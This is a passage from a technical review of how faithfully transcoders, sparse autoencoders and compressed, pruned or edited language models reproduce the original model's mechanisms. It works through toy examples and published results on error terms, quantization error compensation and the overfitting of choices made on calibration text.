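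The method had a larger effect with several autoencoders inserted at once, because their errors compound. With seven in Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced the loss from 7.83 to 2.78, equivalent to reducing perplexity from about 2,500 to 16. In this experiment the method could also change layers before the autoencoders, so some of the improvement may have come from making the vectors easier to reconstruct.

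Chen, Engels and Tegmark present the method as promising for circuit analysis, which traces how features affect each other. It lets researchers study several autoencoders together without adding back everything they fail to capture. But the resulting circuit describes the adapted model. If a later layer has learned to infer a missing feature from the features that usually occur with it, the circuit will contain a connection that the original model may not have. The held-out text came from the same collection as the training text, so testing on it wouldn't necessarily reveal this.

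### A transcoder that memorises an input

A replacement can also misrepresent the mechanism even when later layers don't compensate for its errors. Olah (2025) illustrates this in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note he asks readers to treat as preliminary. He distinguishes modelling a representation from modelling a computation. A sparse autoencoder describes what a vector contains, so an awkward set of features may be hard to use but need not misrepresent the contents. A transcoder models a computation, and many different computations can produce the same outputs on a given set of inputs.

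The original model in his example takes the absolute value of each input coordinate:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

Most coordinates are zero, and the others are random numbers between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data recovers the two ReLU features for each coordinate almost exactly. Olah then changes the training data so that 5 percent of it consists of copies of a single input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$. The original function still treats $p$ like any other input.

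The transcoder now learns an additional feature for $p$:

$$y \mathrel{+}= p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

It also changes its features for the first three coordinates so that they stay inactive on $p$. The sparsity penalty favours this change because the memorised version processes $p$ with one active feature instead of the three that the correct mechanism needs. If 5 percent of inputs are copies of $p$, this lowers the average number of active features per input by 0.1.

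A simplified version with invented weights shows where the two mechanisms diverge. It uses only the first three coordinates, which are assumed to be nonnegative. The memorising feature is $g = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$, which adds the same amount to all three outputs. The feature for the first output is $r_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - 0.6x_2 - 0.6x_3)$, and $r_2$ and $r_3$ follow the same pattern.

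| Input | Original output | $g$ | $r_1, r_2, r_3$ | Transcoder output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0, 0) | (0.7, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.7, 0, 0 | (0.7, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 0, 0, 0 | (1, 1, 1) |
| (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 1, 1) | 0.9 | 0, 0, 0 | (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.4, 0.4, 0 | (0.4, 0.4, 0) |

The transcoder is exact on the repeated input and whenever only one coordinate is active. It fails when two coordinates are active without the third. It also fails when we lower only the first coordinate of $p$, because this lowers all three outputs. No later module is involved, so nothing cancels an inherited error. The transcoder's features depend on each other, but it fails because it fits the training data through a different mechanism.

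Olah expects this kind of divergence to be limited in practice because a transcoder must match the model one step at a time. He compares this to forcing two sorting algorithms to have the same memory contents after every step, which would probably make them the same algorithm. Even so, the toy transcoder diverges within a single step.

His suggested remedy compares Jacobians, the matrices of derivatives that Patrawala and colleagues used to study neighbouring layers. At $p$, each of the original's outputs depends only on its own input coordinate, but the memorising feature makes each output depend on all three. Olah adds the squared difference between the two Jacobians to the training loss:

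$$\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{transcoder}}\|_F^2$$

This removed the memorising feature, although the features for the three coordinates were still slightly altered. A transcoder can avoid the penalty by using features with large weights and very negative biases, because such features have large derivatives but are barely active. Matching the derivatives exactly may also be undesirable. If a real model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other features, some of the model's derivatives are side effects that a good explanation should leave out.

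### Transcoders compared with the neurons they replace

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) looked for mechanistic differences in real models by examining 13 publicly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. Some transcoder features closely matched a single neuron of the original MLP, with similar input and output weights. These "neuron features" accounted for about half of all feature activations in late layers but few in early layers.

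The transcoders' derivatives agreed with the MLP's mainly on these neuron features. The other features matched less well and varied more between training runs. Many still corresponded to recognisable concepts, so a feature that a person can interpret is not necessarily one that the original MLP computes. Like Olah's example, this is evidence of different mechanisms within a module, not of cancellation between modules.

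Shabalin and Piotrowski's comparison of outputs is more ambiguous. They simplified MLPs by keeping only the most active neurons, about 50 per token, and then trained a linear map to correct the result, using both reconstruction error and the model's final output. The corrected neurons reproduced the model's next-token probabilities better than transcoders did, but still had a much larger reconstruction error. They conclude that transcoders capture some structure that doesn't affect the model's behaviour.

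That conclusion may be right, but Braun and colleagues treated good outputs despite poor reconstruction as a possible sign that a replacement works by a different route. The linear map was trained partly on the final output and could have learned to exploit later layers. The harmless explanation has some support in late layers, where the selected neurons matched the original Jacobian at least as well as the transcoder did, even without the linear map. This suggests that the neurons retain much of the original mechanism, but it doesn't test what the trained map adds.

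### Cross-layer transcoders that skip a step

Cross-layer transcoders can diverge more freely because a feature in an early layer can directly supply the output of a later one. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (ICML 2026) demonstrates this in a model with hand-set weights. The model computes whether exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is true and exactly one of $c$ and $d$ is true. Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false.

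The first layer compares the members of each pair:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

One of $e$ and $f$ is 1 if $a$ and $b$ differ, and both are 0 otherwise. The same holds for $g$ and $h$ with the other pair. The second layer combines the results:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$$

The result is 1 only if both pairs differ. The second layer therefore needs the first layer's results.

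The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reproduced both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer features. Its first-layer features formed a lookup table that wrote the final answer directly. A circuit drawn from it would show the inputs causing $i$ but omit the intermediate results. Ordinary transcoders, one for each layer, also reproduced the outputs perfectly, but their second-layer features used the intermediate results.

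The sparsity penalty favours the shortcut. Once a feature is active in the first layer, letting it write to later layers costs little more. The penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use depends on the length of all of a feature's output vectors joined together. Four output vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other would have a joint length of 2, because joining them adds squared lengths: $\sqrt{1+1+1+1} = 2$. Penalising them separately would give a total of 4. (The joint length is 2 whatever their directions, since each vector occupies its own coordinates.)

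Some features in the lookup table offset each other. Features that raise $i$ are also active on inputs where the answer is false, and other features lower $i$ again. This cancellation happens within one replacement. It doesn't show that the second layer corrects an error from the first, since the transcoder has no active features there.

### Is agreement on new inputs enough?

In an online discussion, a reader asked the researchers to find inputs on which the transcoder and the original give different outputs, for example by using values other than 1 and −1. The reader thought an unfaithful circuit mattered only if it led to wrong predictions about new inputs. The researchers agreed that a faithful replacement should also work on new data, but argued that working on new data is not enough to make it faithful. For example, two models might multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated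 addition and the other by the method taught in school, so their outputs would always agree even though their circuits differed.

The Boolean example supports the researchers' point. Consider a hand-built shortcut that calculates the final result in one step:

$$i' = \sum_{s,t \in \{-1,1\}} \text{ReLU}\big(s(a-b) + t(c-d) - 3\big)$$

This circuit has the same single-step structure as the trained transcoder, but it is not the same circuit. It agrees with the original on all 16 inputs and on every other input whose coordinates lie between −1 and 1. Both circuits compute $\text{ReLU}(|a-b| + |c-d| - 3)$ if $|a-b|$ and $|c-d|$ are both at least 1, and give 0 otherwise. Testing fractional inputs in this range would therefore show no difference between them.

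Editing an intermediate result reveals the difference between the circuits. For the input $(1, -1, 1, -1)$, both give 1. Setting $e$ to 0 changes the original's output to 0, but the shortcut still gives 1 because it doesn't use $e$. The circuits can also differ on inputs outside the range. With $a = b = 0$, $c = 1.25$ and $d = -1.25$, the original gives 0.5 and the shortcut gives 0. The reader's standard is enough to predict outputs on a known range of inputs, but not to predict the effects of changing an intermediate result.

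It is less clear how often real cross-layer transcoders take such shortcuts. In GPT-2 Small, the researchers found that the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Ordinary transcoders, one per layer and also trained jointly, had similar numbers in every layer. This difference fits their explanation but doesn't establish it, because nobody knows the true circuit.

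In their most detailed example, Gemma-2-2B predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" in the MIT software licence. Per-layer transcoders contained a general feature for present-tense verbs. Steering it changed the prediction to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence. The researchers could not find a counterpart in the cross-layer transcoder, whose circuit looked like pure memorisation. The steering results suggest that the general feature has a real effect, but the researchers acknowledge that some of the intermediate structure might be an artefact of the per-layer transcoder.

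Ameisen and colleagues noticed a related difference between per-layer and cross-layer transcoders when a model completed "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". In the per-layer transcoders, features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed this chain, which made the circuit easier to read but would be unfaithful if the original model contains the chain.

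The Boolean transcoder agrees 100 percent of the time and still lacks a step, so high agreement does not rule out a poor replacement as the reason a circuit is missing. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) concludes that the quality of its replacement cannot explain a certain missing circuit, because the replacement chose the same most likely token as the original model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, 98.7 percent of the time.

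### What error terms add back

Replacing every MLP in a real model usually changes its output. Ameisen and colleagues tested their largest cross-layer transcoder for an 18-layer model on prompts that the original model predicted correctly, but with less than 80 percent confidence. With the transcoder replacing the MLPs, the model chose the same next token on 50 percent of these prompts. Errors can compound because each layer receives input from earlier replacements, while the transcoder was trained on input from the original layers.

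To study a particular prompt, they therefore add an error term at every layer and token position. If the original MLP outputs $y(x)$ and the transcoder predicts $\hat{y}(x)$, the error term is

$$\varepsilon = y(x) - \hat{y}(x)$$

They also hold the attention patterns and normalization scale factors at their original values. They call the result a local replacement model. It matches every activation and output of the original exactly, however poor the transcoder. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same approach with per-layer transcoders, notes that the match holds only for the given input because the error terms are specific to that input.

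An error term is like a correction calibrated on a single prompt. The researcher calculates it from the original model, and it offsets the transcoder's error exactly, so no later layer has to compensate. The exact match is therefore not evidence that the model's own modules cancel each other's errors.

The error terms stay constant when someone edits the prompt's activations. If an edit changes the input of the MLP by $D$, the original output changes by $y(x+D) - y(x)$ and the replacement's output by $\hat{y}(x+D) - \hat{y}(x)$. The error term cancels out of the second expression, so including it does not ensure that the two changes match. In the simplified version of Olah's example, the error term for $p$ is zero, yet the replacement still gives the wrong result when one coordinate is lowered.

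Ameisen and colleagues measured this response by making the same changes in the original model and the local replacement model. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over later layers. The researchers suspect that the fixed scale factors explain much of the error in the size of the changes.

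Constant error terms can also hide cancellation that exists in the original model. In the earlier example, an upstream signal $s$ is partly cancelled by a counterweight of $-0.4s$. If the transcoder fails to capture the counterweight, the error term supplies the $-0.4s$ instead. When an edit halves the upstream signal, the counterweight in the original model halves too, and the total becomes $0.3s$. In the replacement, the error term stays at $-0.4s$, and the total falls to $0.1s$. The replacement exaggerates the effect of the edit because its error term doesn't change with the upstream signal.

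Error terms can contribute substantially. In the graphs that Ameisen and colleagues draw of influences between features, error terms are sources with no inputs. With their largest cross-layer transcoder, paths from the input tokens accounted for 61 percent of the influence on the output, and error terms for the rest. With per-layer transcoders of the same total size, the input tokens' share was only 37 percent.

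Circuits built from sparse autoencoders have the same problem. In work by Marks and colleagues on subject-verb agreement, discussed in the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), removing the error terms from the residual stream severely disrupted the model. The circuits small enough to interpret had a faithfulness score of only 0.21, on a scale where 1 matches the performance of the full model and 0 matches that of a model with every component replaced by its average.

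Unusual text can make error terms dominate the explanation. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model a malware request with scrambled letters and altered capitalization, and the model refused it. Almost all the nodes at the altered words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace which parts of the request led to the refusal.

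## Compressed language models: do corrections fitted on calibration text hold on new text?

The error terms in a local replacement model hold only for a single prompt. Corrections in a compressed model must hold more widely, because the compression method fits them once, on a small calibration sample, and the model then applies them to all its input. The most direct test of whether they still help is to run the same model on new text with and without them.

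### How quantization methods pass error forward

Arai and Ichikawa's Quantization Error Propagation (QEP) quantizes a model's weight matrices in order, from first to last. For each matrix, it compares the input in the original model with the input in the partly quantized model, fits a least-squares correction to the difference, and rounds the corrected weights. The remaining error becomes part of the next matrix's input.

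Suppose a matrix consists of the single weight 2 and receives 10 in the original model but 9 in the quantized one. GPTQ on its own aims for an output of 18, the original weight times the altered input. *FADE* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that even an accurate fit to such a target can preserve the error from earlier layers. QEP aims for 20 at full strength and 19 at half strength.

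Guo names GPTAQ, Qronos, NestQuant and WaterSIC as other methods that share this target, which the GPTAQ paper calls asymmetric calibration. They differ in how they round and how they solve for the weights, so results for QEP may not apply to all of them. The WaterSIC paper reports that the correction became "increasingly unstable in deeper layers" of larger models. WaterSIC therefore uses a search to set the correction's strength for each layer, and in most deeper layers of Qwen3-8B the resulting strength was close to zero.

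### The published results for compensation

Arai and Ichikawa measured perplexity on the Wikipedia articles of WikiText-2 for four quantization methods, five models and three bit widths. They usually applied QEP's correction at half strength. By Guo's count, QEP lowered perplexity in 53 of the 60 comparisons. All seven exceptions used 2 bits per weight and had perplexity above 1,000 with or without QEP, which is too high for the models to be useful.

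In a public discussion with reviewers, Arai and Ichikawa also gave perplexities for different strengths of the correction, using GPTQ at 3 bits:

| Model | No correction | Half strength | Full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 10.88 | 7.90 | 8.17 |
| Llama-2-70B | 4.86 | 4.10 | 4.77 |

Full strength kept 91 percent of the improvement on the smaller model but only 12 percent on the larger one. The second row isn't a clean comparison, because the half-strength run left one matrix in each MLP uncorrected. Arai and Ichikawa attribute the loss at full strength to overfitting. That agrees with the earlier two-feature example, in which half the correction was less accurate on the calibration data but tolerated a larger shift. But test perplexity alone can't confirm this explanation. If the cause is overfitting, full strength should give lower error than half strength on the calibration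 text and higher error on new text.

### Two small models on held-out tokens

Guo made this comparison for individual weight matrices in two small language models, SmolLM2-135M and Pythia-160M. Guo first rounded all the matrices to a grid comparable to 4 bits, then fitted a half-strength correction for one matrix at a time on 4,096 calibration tokens. After rounding the corrected weights, Guo measured how far the matrix's output was from the original, then repeated the measurement with the same correction on 2,048 other tokens.

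| Model | Calibration text | Matrices | Worse on calibration tokens | Worse on held-out tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | WikiText-2 | 210 | 0 | 19 |
| SmolLM2-135M | A novel | 210 | 0 | 0 |
| Pythia-160M | WikiText-2 | 48 | 0 | 11 |
| Pythia-160M | A novel | 48 | 0 | 12 |

"Worse" means that the correction increased the output error. The counts hardly changed when Guo repeated the test with 16 different sets of random rounding, so the worse results on held-out tokens were not due to chance in the rounding. In those runs, only two of 8,096 cases got worse on the calibration tokens.

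Ordinary overfitting could explain the pattern. Suppose a linear function of the matrix's input can predict one part of the inherited error, with mean square $S$, and the unpredictable remainder has mean square $N$. A least-squares fit also picks up some of the remainder by accident. If it estimates $p$ coefficients from $n$ independent, normally distributed samples, then on new data from the same distribution a correction of strength $\alpha$ leaves a mean squared error of

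$$(1-\alpha)^2 S + N + \alpha^2 N\,\frac{p}{n-p-1}$$

compared with $S + N$ without any correction.

Most matrices in Pythia-160M have 768 inputs, but the last matrix in each MLP has 3,072. With 4,096 tokens, the fraction in the formula is 0.23 for a narrow matrix and 3.0 for a wide one. Correcting a wide matrix therefore does harm once $N$ exceeds $S$ at half strength, or a third of $S$ at full strength. For a narrow matrix at half strength, $N$ would have to exceed 13 times $S$ before the correction did harm. The model has twelve wide matrices, one per layer, which is close to the eleven or twelve matrices that got worse. This explanation is plausible but untested, because we can't tell from the counts whether these are the same matrices, and neighbouring tokens in a text are not independent. If it is right, a calibration sample too small for the number of coefficients can cause the losses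 even when the type of text stays the same.

A correction can also fail for numerical reasons, and then it does badly even on the calibration data. Lee, Chang and Yeh (2026, *QUASAR*) found this in an image-classification transformer with 4-bit weights and activations. In some layers, the inputs hardly varied along certain directions, so inverting the Gram matrix produced enormous coefficients. In three of five runs, accuracy fell almost to chance. One layer's correction left an error about 70 times as large as the one it should have reduced, so a common selection rule would have discarded it. Once Lee and colleagues ignored the directions with little variation, that layer's correction was the most valuable in the model. Guo's small-model test also ignored such directions, and with ordinary rounding no correction failed on the calibration tokens, so numerical failure is an unlikely cause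 there.

A real quantizer would also clip some corrected weights if its grid ended at the largest original weight in each row, a problem this test avoided. In Pythia-160M, the correction pushed about 9 percent of the weights past that limit at half strength and 17 to 18 percent at full strength. In SmolLM2-135M, the share at half strength was only 0.2 percent.

### Opposition that needs no calibration text

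Guo's small values of $c/d$ showed that new rounding errors in these two models cancelled too little of the inherited error for the loss of that cancellation to make compensation harmful. But Chen and colleagues found strong cancellation in quantized models. They rounded the weights of Qwen3-32B to a 4-bit format without calibration and followed the error through its 64 layers. Over the first 48 layers, cancellation between new and inherited errors offset 50.2 percent of the squared error that the new errors would otherwise have added. In a copy of the model with random weights, the interaction between new and inherited errors was never more than 0.16 percent of a layer's new error, and the final error was 5.5 times as large.

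The two results are consistent because they concern different pairs of errors. Guo compares the inherited error with the error from rounding the current matrix. Chen and colleagues compare the inherited error with the whole change in what a layer adds to the residual stream, which also includes the trained layer's response to its altered input. That response accounted for 99.9 percent of the opposition to the inherited error, and the layer's own rounding for less than 0.1 percent. In both studies, the error from rounding a layer's own weights offset little of the inherited error.

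To test whether this opposition limits the error, Chen and colleagues changed the direction of the new errors in layers 17 to 48 but kept their lengths. Turning them at right angles to the inherited error made the final error, relative to the length of the stream, 2.9 times as large. Reversing them wherever they opposed the inherited error made it 8.4 times as large. The opposition looked much the same in a smaller Qwen model after plain rounding and after two calibration-based methods, GPTQ and AWQ. Since plain rounding uses no calibration text, the opposition can't be a product of calibration.

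At about 0.28 percent of token positions, however, the error grew beyond what the opposition could contain, and the length of the stream departed sharply from its original value. Only some of these cases led to wrong outputs. Chen and colleagues left them out of their averages and analysed them separately. Cancellation that held on average was therefore insufficient on particular inputs, even though the study neither fitted a correction nor deliberately shifted the data.

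Full compensation would also change this natural opposition. It aims to make each matrix respond as if its input were clean, so a perfect correction would remove the layer's response to inherited error, including the helpful part. On Chen and colleagues' figures, this should still be an improvement, because the new errors it would eliminate add about twice as much to the squared error as their opposition removes. A real correction only approximates a perfect one, as closely as its calibration sample allows.

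### Choosing the strength on larger models

Guo then ran two whole networks, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B with weights rounded to 4 bits, with and without compensation. Guo fitted the corrections on 2,048 tokens of WikiText-2 training text and chose their strengths using another 4,096 tokens from the same source, the selection text. Guo repeated the procedure with three draws of text and tested each model on 16,384 tokens of WikiText-2 test text and 16,384 tokens of *Pride and Prejudice*.

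The fit included a ridge penalty, which shrinks the correction most along directions in which the input varies little. Even at nominal full strength, the correction removed only half of the predictable inherited error along a direction with average variation. The results therefore apply to a weaker correction than the formula without a penalty would give.

One version of each model used half strength throughout. Others used zero, half or full strength, chosen separately for each of four groups of matrices in every layer. The "local" rule picked the strength that gave the smallest error in the group's own output. The "network" rule picked the strength that gave the lowest loss for the whole network on the selection text, with later layers rounded but not yet corrected. The table gives perplexities averaged over the three draws.

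| Model | Test text | No correction | Half strength | Local rule | Network rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | WikiText-2 | 12.643 | 12.320 | 12.119 | 11.970 |
| Qwen3-8B | Novel | 12.875 | 12.618 | 12.665 | 12.613 |
| Llama-3-8B | WikiText-2 | 8.264 | 8.031 | 8.018 | 8.075 |
| Llama-3-8B | Novel | 5.786 | 5.625 | 5.586 | 5.766 |

Applying the corrections at half strength gave lower perplexity than applying none in all twelve combinations of model, text and draw. The average reduction was 2 to 3 percent, and it was about as large on the novel as on Wikipedia articles. In this experiment, corrections fitted on a few pages of an encyclopedia also worked on nineteenth-century fiction. Both test texts may have been in the models' training data, but neither was used to fit the corrections.

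The network rule did not transfer to new text as well as the local rule. On Llama-3-8B, it did worse than the local rule in all six comparisons, and in one draw it did worse on the novel than no correction. Yet on the selection text, none of its 816 decisions across both models had raised the loss compared with leaving that group uncorrected.

In a follow-up with two of the draws, Guo measured the same pairs of models on several texts. With 4,096 selection tokens, the network rule's version of Llama-3-8B had a loss 0.021 per token lower than the local rule's on the selection text. On new text, its loss was higher than the local rule's, by 0.007 on WikiText-2 and by 0.075 on the novel, where the gap amounts to about 8 percent more perplexity. With 32,768 selection tokens, its lead on the selection text shrank to 0.009, and its deficits on WikiText-2 and the novel shrank to 0.0025 and 0.030.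 On Qwen3-8B, the network rule stayed ahead at every size, though its lead was largest at 16,384 tokens and smaller at 32,768.

### Why a better score on the selection text could mislead

Choosing the best of several noisy scores should produce some of this reversal. Suppose three strengths are equally good, but their scores on a small text vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.0002. The best-scoring one will look about 0.00017 better than it is. The network rule involves 128 such choices for Llama-3-8B, so the apparent gain could add up to about 0.02 without any real improvement.

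Guo measured an overestimate of this size. The network rule's gains over the uncorrected model were larger on the selection text than on other text from the same source, by 0.022 on Llama-3-8B and 0.034 on Qwen3-8B. The local rule showed no such overestimate. The network rule still helped Qwen3-8B because its lead over the local rule on the selection text was 0.052, more than twice its lead on Llama-3-8B, and part of that lead remained on the other text.

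In one draw, the network rule led on the selection text by about six standard errors, then fell behind on other text from the same source. The standard error, the usual measure of uncertainty, measures how much the difference between two finished models varies across stretches of text. It does not account for the many choices made on the selection text to produce one of those models.

Guo tested two more specific explanations. The first was that the overestimate came from using the same text for every decision. Fresh text for each decision should then have reduced it, but it rose from 0.031–0.043 to 0.070–0.083. Each decision still favoured the strength that did best on the same text used to measure its gain. The second explanation was that the rule chose a strength while later layers were uncorrected, and the choice no longer suited them after correction. In a replay of 48 decisions, correcting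 the later layers changed the preferred strength on the selection text 11 times, but none of these changes recurred on other text.

Fragile cancellation could be part of the explanation. Selecting by final loss can favor a strength because its error happens to offset an error elsewhere in the network on the selection text. The local rule can't do this, since it measures only one group's output. But even if no errors cancelled between layers, the same overestimate would arise if each choice suited a few tokens in the selection text. Guo did not measure the cross term in the larger models or identify the cause of the losses on new text.

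Choosing the strength from local errors was more dependable, even at 2 bits. Guo applied the formula for the best strength with a fixed rounding error, adapted to the ridge penalty, to 48 groups of matrices in the two larger models. In 47 of them, the resulting strength gave a smaller output error on other text than half strength did, with average reductions between 6 and 9 percent. These errors were measured on the outputs of individual groups, so they don't show how much the finished model would improve.

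### Replacing removed layers

Quantization keeps every layer and disturbs it slightly. Removing a layer leaves a much larger gap in the residual stream. Bahri, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-LLM Distribution Shift Correction in Depth-Pruned LLMs*, fill the gap with a small linear adapter. If $h$ is the stream before the missing layer, written as a row vector, the adapter passes on

$$\hat{h} = h + hA + b$$

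where least squares with a ridge penalty fits the matrix $A$ and the vector $b$ to what the layer used to add. The fit needs 256 samples of web text. In Llama-3.1-8B, an adapter costs less than 0.25 percent of the computation of the layer it replaces.

Bahri and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers from four models, trying six rules for choosing the layers, and tested the results on seven multiple-choice benchmarks. The adapters raised average accuracy in 22 of the 24 combinations of model and rule. The table shows some of the largest gains and both losses.

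| Model | Layers removed | Original model | Without adapters | With adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Those that change the stream least | 71.0 | 57.2 | 61.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Late layers, except the last | 71.0 | 43.3 | 59.1 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | Late layers, except the last | 65.5 | 49.3 | 53.8 |
| Vicuna-7B | Late layers, except the last | 66.8 | 53.5 | 53.0 |
| Vicuna-7B | Those whose removal raises perplexity least | 66.8 | 55.3 | 50.9 |

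The count of 22 overstates the success somewhat. Three of the benchmarks have two answer choices per question and four have about four, so guessing would score about 36 percent on average. In five combinations the model scored below 38 percent without adapters, which is so close to guessing that small gains mean little. The large gains on Llama-3.1-8B are real, and the perplexity results support them. With its late layers removed, the model had a perplexity on WikiText-2 of 1,179 without adapters and 51 with them, even though the adapters had been fitted on other text.

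By default, Bahri and colleagues fit each adapter separately, on clean inputs from the original model, so a later adapter can't learn to offset the errors of an earlier one. To see whether this lowers accuracy, they also fitted the adapters in sequence on Llama-3.1-8B, inserting each one before collecting inputs for the next. When they removed the layers that change the stream least, separate fitting scored 56.6 and sequential fitting 56.3. When they removed late layers, the scores were 54.6 and 55.0, respectively. (These averages use a stricter scale than the table above.) Letting adapters adjust to earlier errors therefore made almost no difference, and the recovered accuracy doesn't require one adapter to offset another.

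An adapter uses a linear function of a layer's input to predict what the whole layer would have added, so it may still rely on regularities in its calibration text. Bahri and colleagues tested this on Vicuna-7B by fitting adapters separately on web pages, Wikipedia articles, and instructions with answers. For each layer-removal rule they tested, average scores differed by at most 1.5 points across the three types of text. Removing late layers caused a loss with all three, so a mismatch between calibration text and test questions is unlikely to be the main cause of that loss.

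They suspect instead that some layers do work that a linear adapter can't imitate, such as moving information between tokens. As evidence, they report that when layers were removed at random from Qwen2-1.5B, the adapters lowered average accuracy from 38.22 to 36.07. This evidence is weak because both scores are close to guessing. The fall came entirely from BoolQ and PIQA, whose combined average dropped from about 57 to 47. Both offer two answers, so the adapters may merely have changed which answer a badly damaged model favours. On the other five benchmarks, the average rose from 30.8 to 31.7. The explanation may be correct, but a test with less severe damage would be needed to support it.

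The form of the adapter mattered too. Bahri and colleagues also fitted a general linear map from $h$ to the original output, without keeping $h$ as a separate term. Both forms can represent the same maps, and plain least squares would find the same one. Yet with the same layers removed from Qwen2-1.5B, the general map scored 37.0 and the adapter 46.9, compared with 45.8 for no correction. The difference must therefore come from the ridge penalty or from any later compression of the fitted matrix. Shrinking $A$ moves the adapter towards making no change, whereas shrinking the general map removes part of the stream. Where the calibration text provides little information about a direction, passing on the existing signal is safer than removing it.

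### When the data come from another domain

A compressed model that does badly on a new kind of data does not by itself show that cancellation failed. Wang and colleagues tested speech-recognition models by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words spoken, which can exceed 100. The transformer Moonshine-Base had an error rate of 3.9 percent on clear audiobook recordings and 7.1 percent on financial recordings. Rounding its weights to 3 bits raised these rates to 7.5 and 122.5 percent. Plain rounding fits no correction to data, so no fitted correction could have failed. The rounding may have damaged something that mattered little for the clear audiobook recordings, or the model itself may have stopped counteracting errors.

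To isolate the effect of compensation, one has to compare the same model with and without it on both kinds of data. Wang and colleagues' main aim was to test a way of setting a different strength for each layer, but their results also contain this comparison. They quantized models with GPTQ alone and with GPTQ plus half-strength QEP, always using 128 audiobook recordings from the LibriSpeech collection for calibration. They tested four of the models, each at 3 and 4 bits, on all of the following data:

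| Test data | Comparisons | Fewer errors with QEP | More errors with QEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks (two LibriSpeech test sets) | 16 | 15 | 1 |
| Financial recordings (SPGISpeech) | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| TED talks (TED-LIUM 3) | 8 | 5 | 3 |

Compensation fitted on audiobooks helped in every comparison on financial recordings. On TED talks it raised the error rate in three comparisons, which looks more like a correction that fails outside its calibration domain. For example, QEP lowered the error rate of the 4-bit Whisper-Base model from 5.5 to 4.9 percent on clear audiobooks but raised it from 19.4 to 20.9 percent on TED talks. The evidence is thin, because the three increases were between 0.4 and 1.5 percentage points and the results varied by about as much between calibration samples.

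Word error rate is also an imperfect measure of whether a correction brings the compressed model closer to the original, as it is meant to. On TED talks, the original Moonshine-Base had an error rate of 17.1 percent, while the 4-bit version had 16.1 percent without QEP and 16.5 percent with it. QEP therefore moved the error rate closer to the original's by making the quantized model slightly less accurate. Finding out whether it also made the transcripts more similar to the original's would require comparing them directly.

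In the same experiments, a strength chosen on one domain did carry over to others. Wang and colleagues tried 21 strengths for each model and bit width on separate LibriSpeech recordings, and the best ones lay between 0.40 and 0.50. These strengths gave fewer errors than a fixed strength of 0.5 in 36 of 38 test settings, which included the financial recordings and TED talks, and tied with it in the other two. Guo's network rule, by contrast, did better on the selection text but worse on new text. Wang and colleagues chose one number for each quantized model, while the network rule chose 128 for Llama-3-8B and so had many more chances to fit chance features of its selection text.

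## Targeted edits: what changes when one part of a simplified model is altered

Text from a new domain is still natural writing, so it repeats many of the feature combinations in the calibration sample. That may be why the corrections Guo fitted on encyclopedia articles also helped on a novel. An edit, however, can separate features that almost always occur together. As in the two-feature example, this can break a correlation that the compensation relies on, even if the compensation works on all ordinary text.

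Suppose an edit makes a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome but leaves the features that usually go with Paris, such as "French". Suppose also that compression has weakened every location signal from 1 to 0.6, and that a downstream module adds the missing 0.4 when features of the matching country are present. Before the edit, Paris gets 0.6 + 0.4 = 1, as in the original model. After the edit, Rome gets only 0.6, because nothing marks the tower as Italian, and Paris still gets 0.4. Rome therefore leads by 0.2, whereas the same edit in the original model would give it a lead of 1. Testing the compressed model on new texts about French buildings would not reveal this difference, since location and country agree in all of them.

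### Editing before or after compression

Knowledge editing changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to particular questions, while machine unlearning changes them to remove particular knowledge. Engineers can do either before or after compressing the model, and the order affects what can go wrong.

If the edit comes first, compression may lose it, because the calibration text will rarely mention the edited fact and the layer-wise objective will barely penalise its loss. If compression comes first, the editing method can adapt the weight change to the compressed model's errors. However, the edit moves rounded weights off their grid and can make pruned weights nonzero again. In *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) therefore compressed the model again after the edit, so "compress first" in their experiments means compress,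 edit, then compress again.

One study edited Llama-3-8B in ten batches of 50 facts, using three methods. Fine-tuning continues training on the new answers, LoRA trains a small low-rank addition to the weights, and MEMIT calculates weight changes for many facts at once in a few MLP layers. Edit success measures how closely the model's answers match the new ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Without compression, edit success was 0.99 for fine-tuning, 1.00 for LoRA and 0.89 for MEMIT.

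| Compression | Fine-tuning, edit first | Fine-tuning, compress first | LoRA, edit first | LoRA, compress first | MEMIT, edit first | MEMIT, compress first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda, 45% of weights pruned | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| SparseGPT, 45% of weights pruned | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
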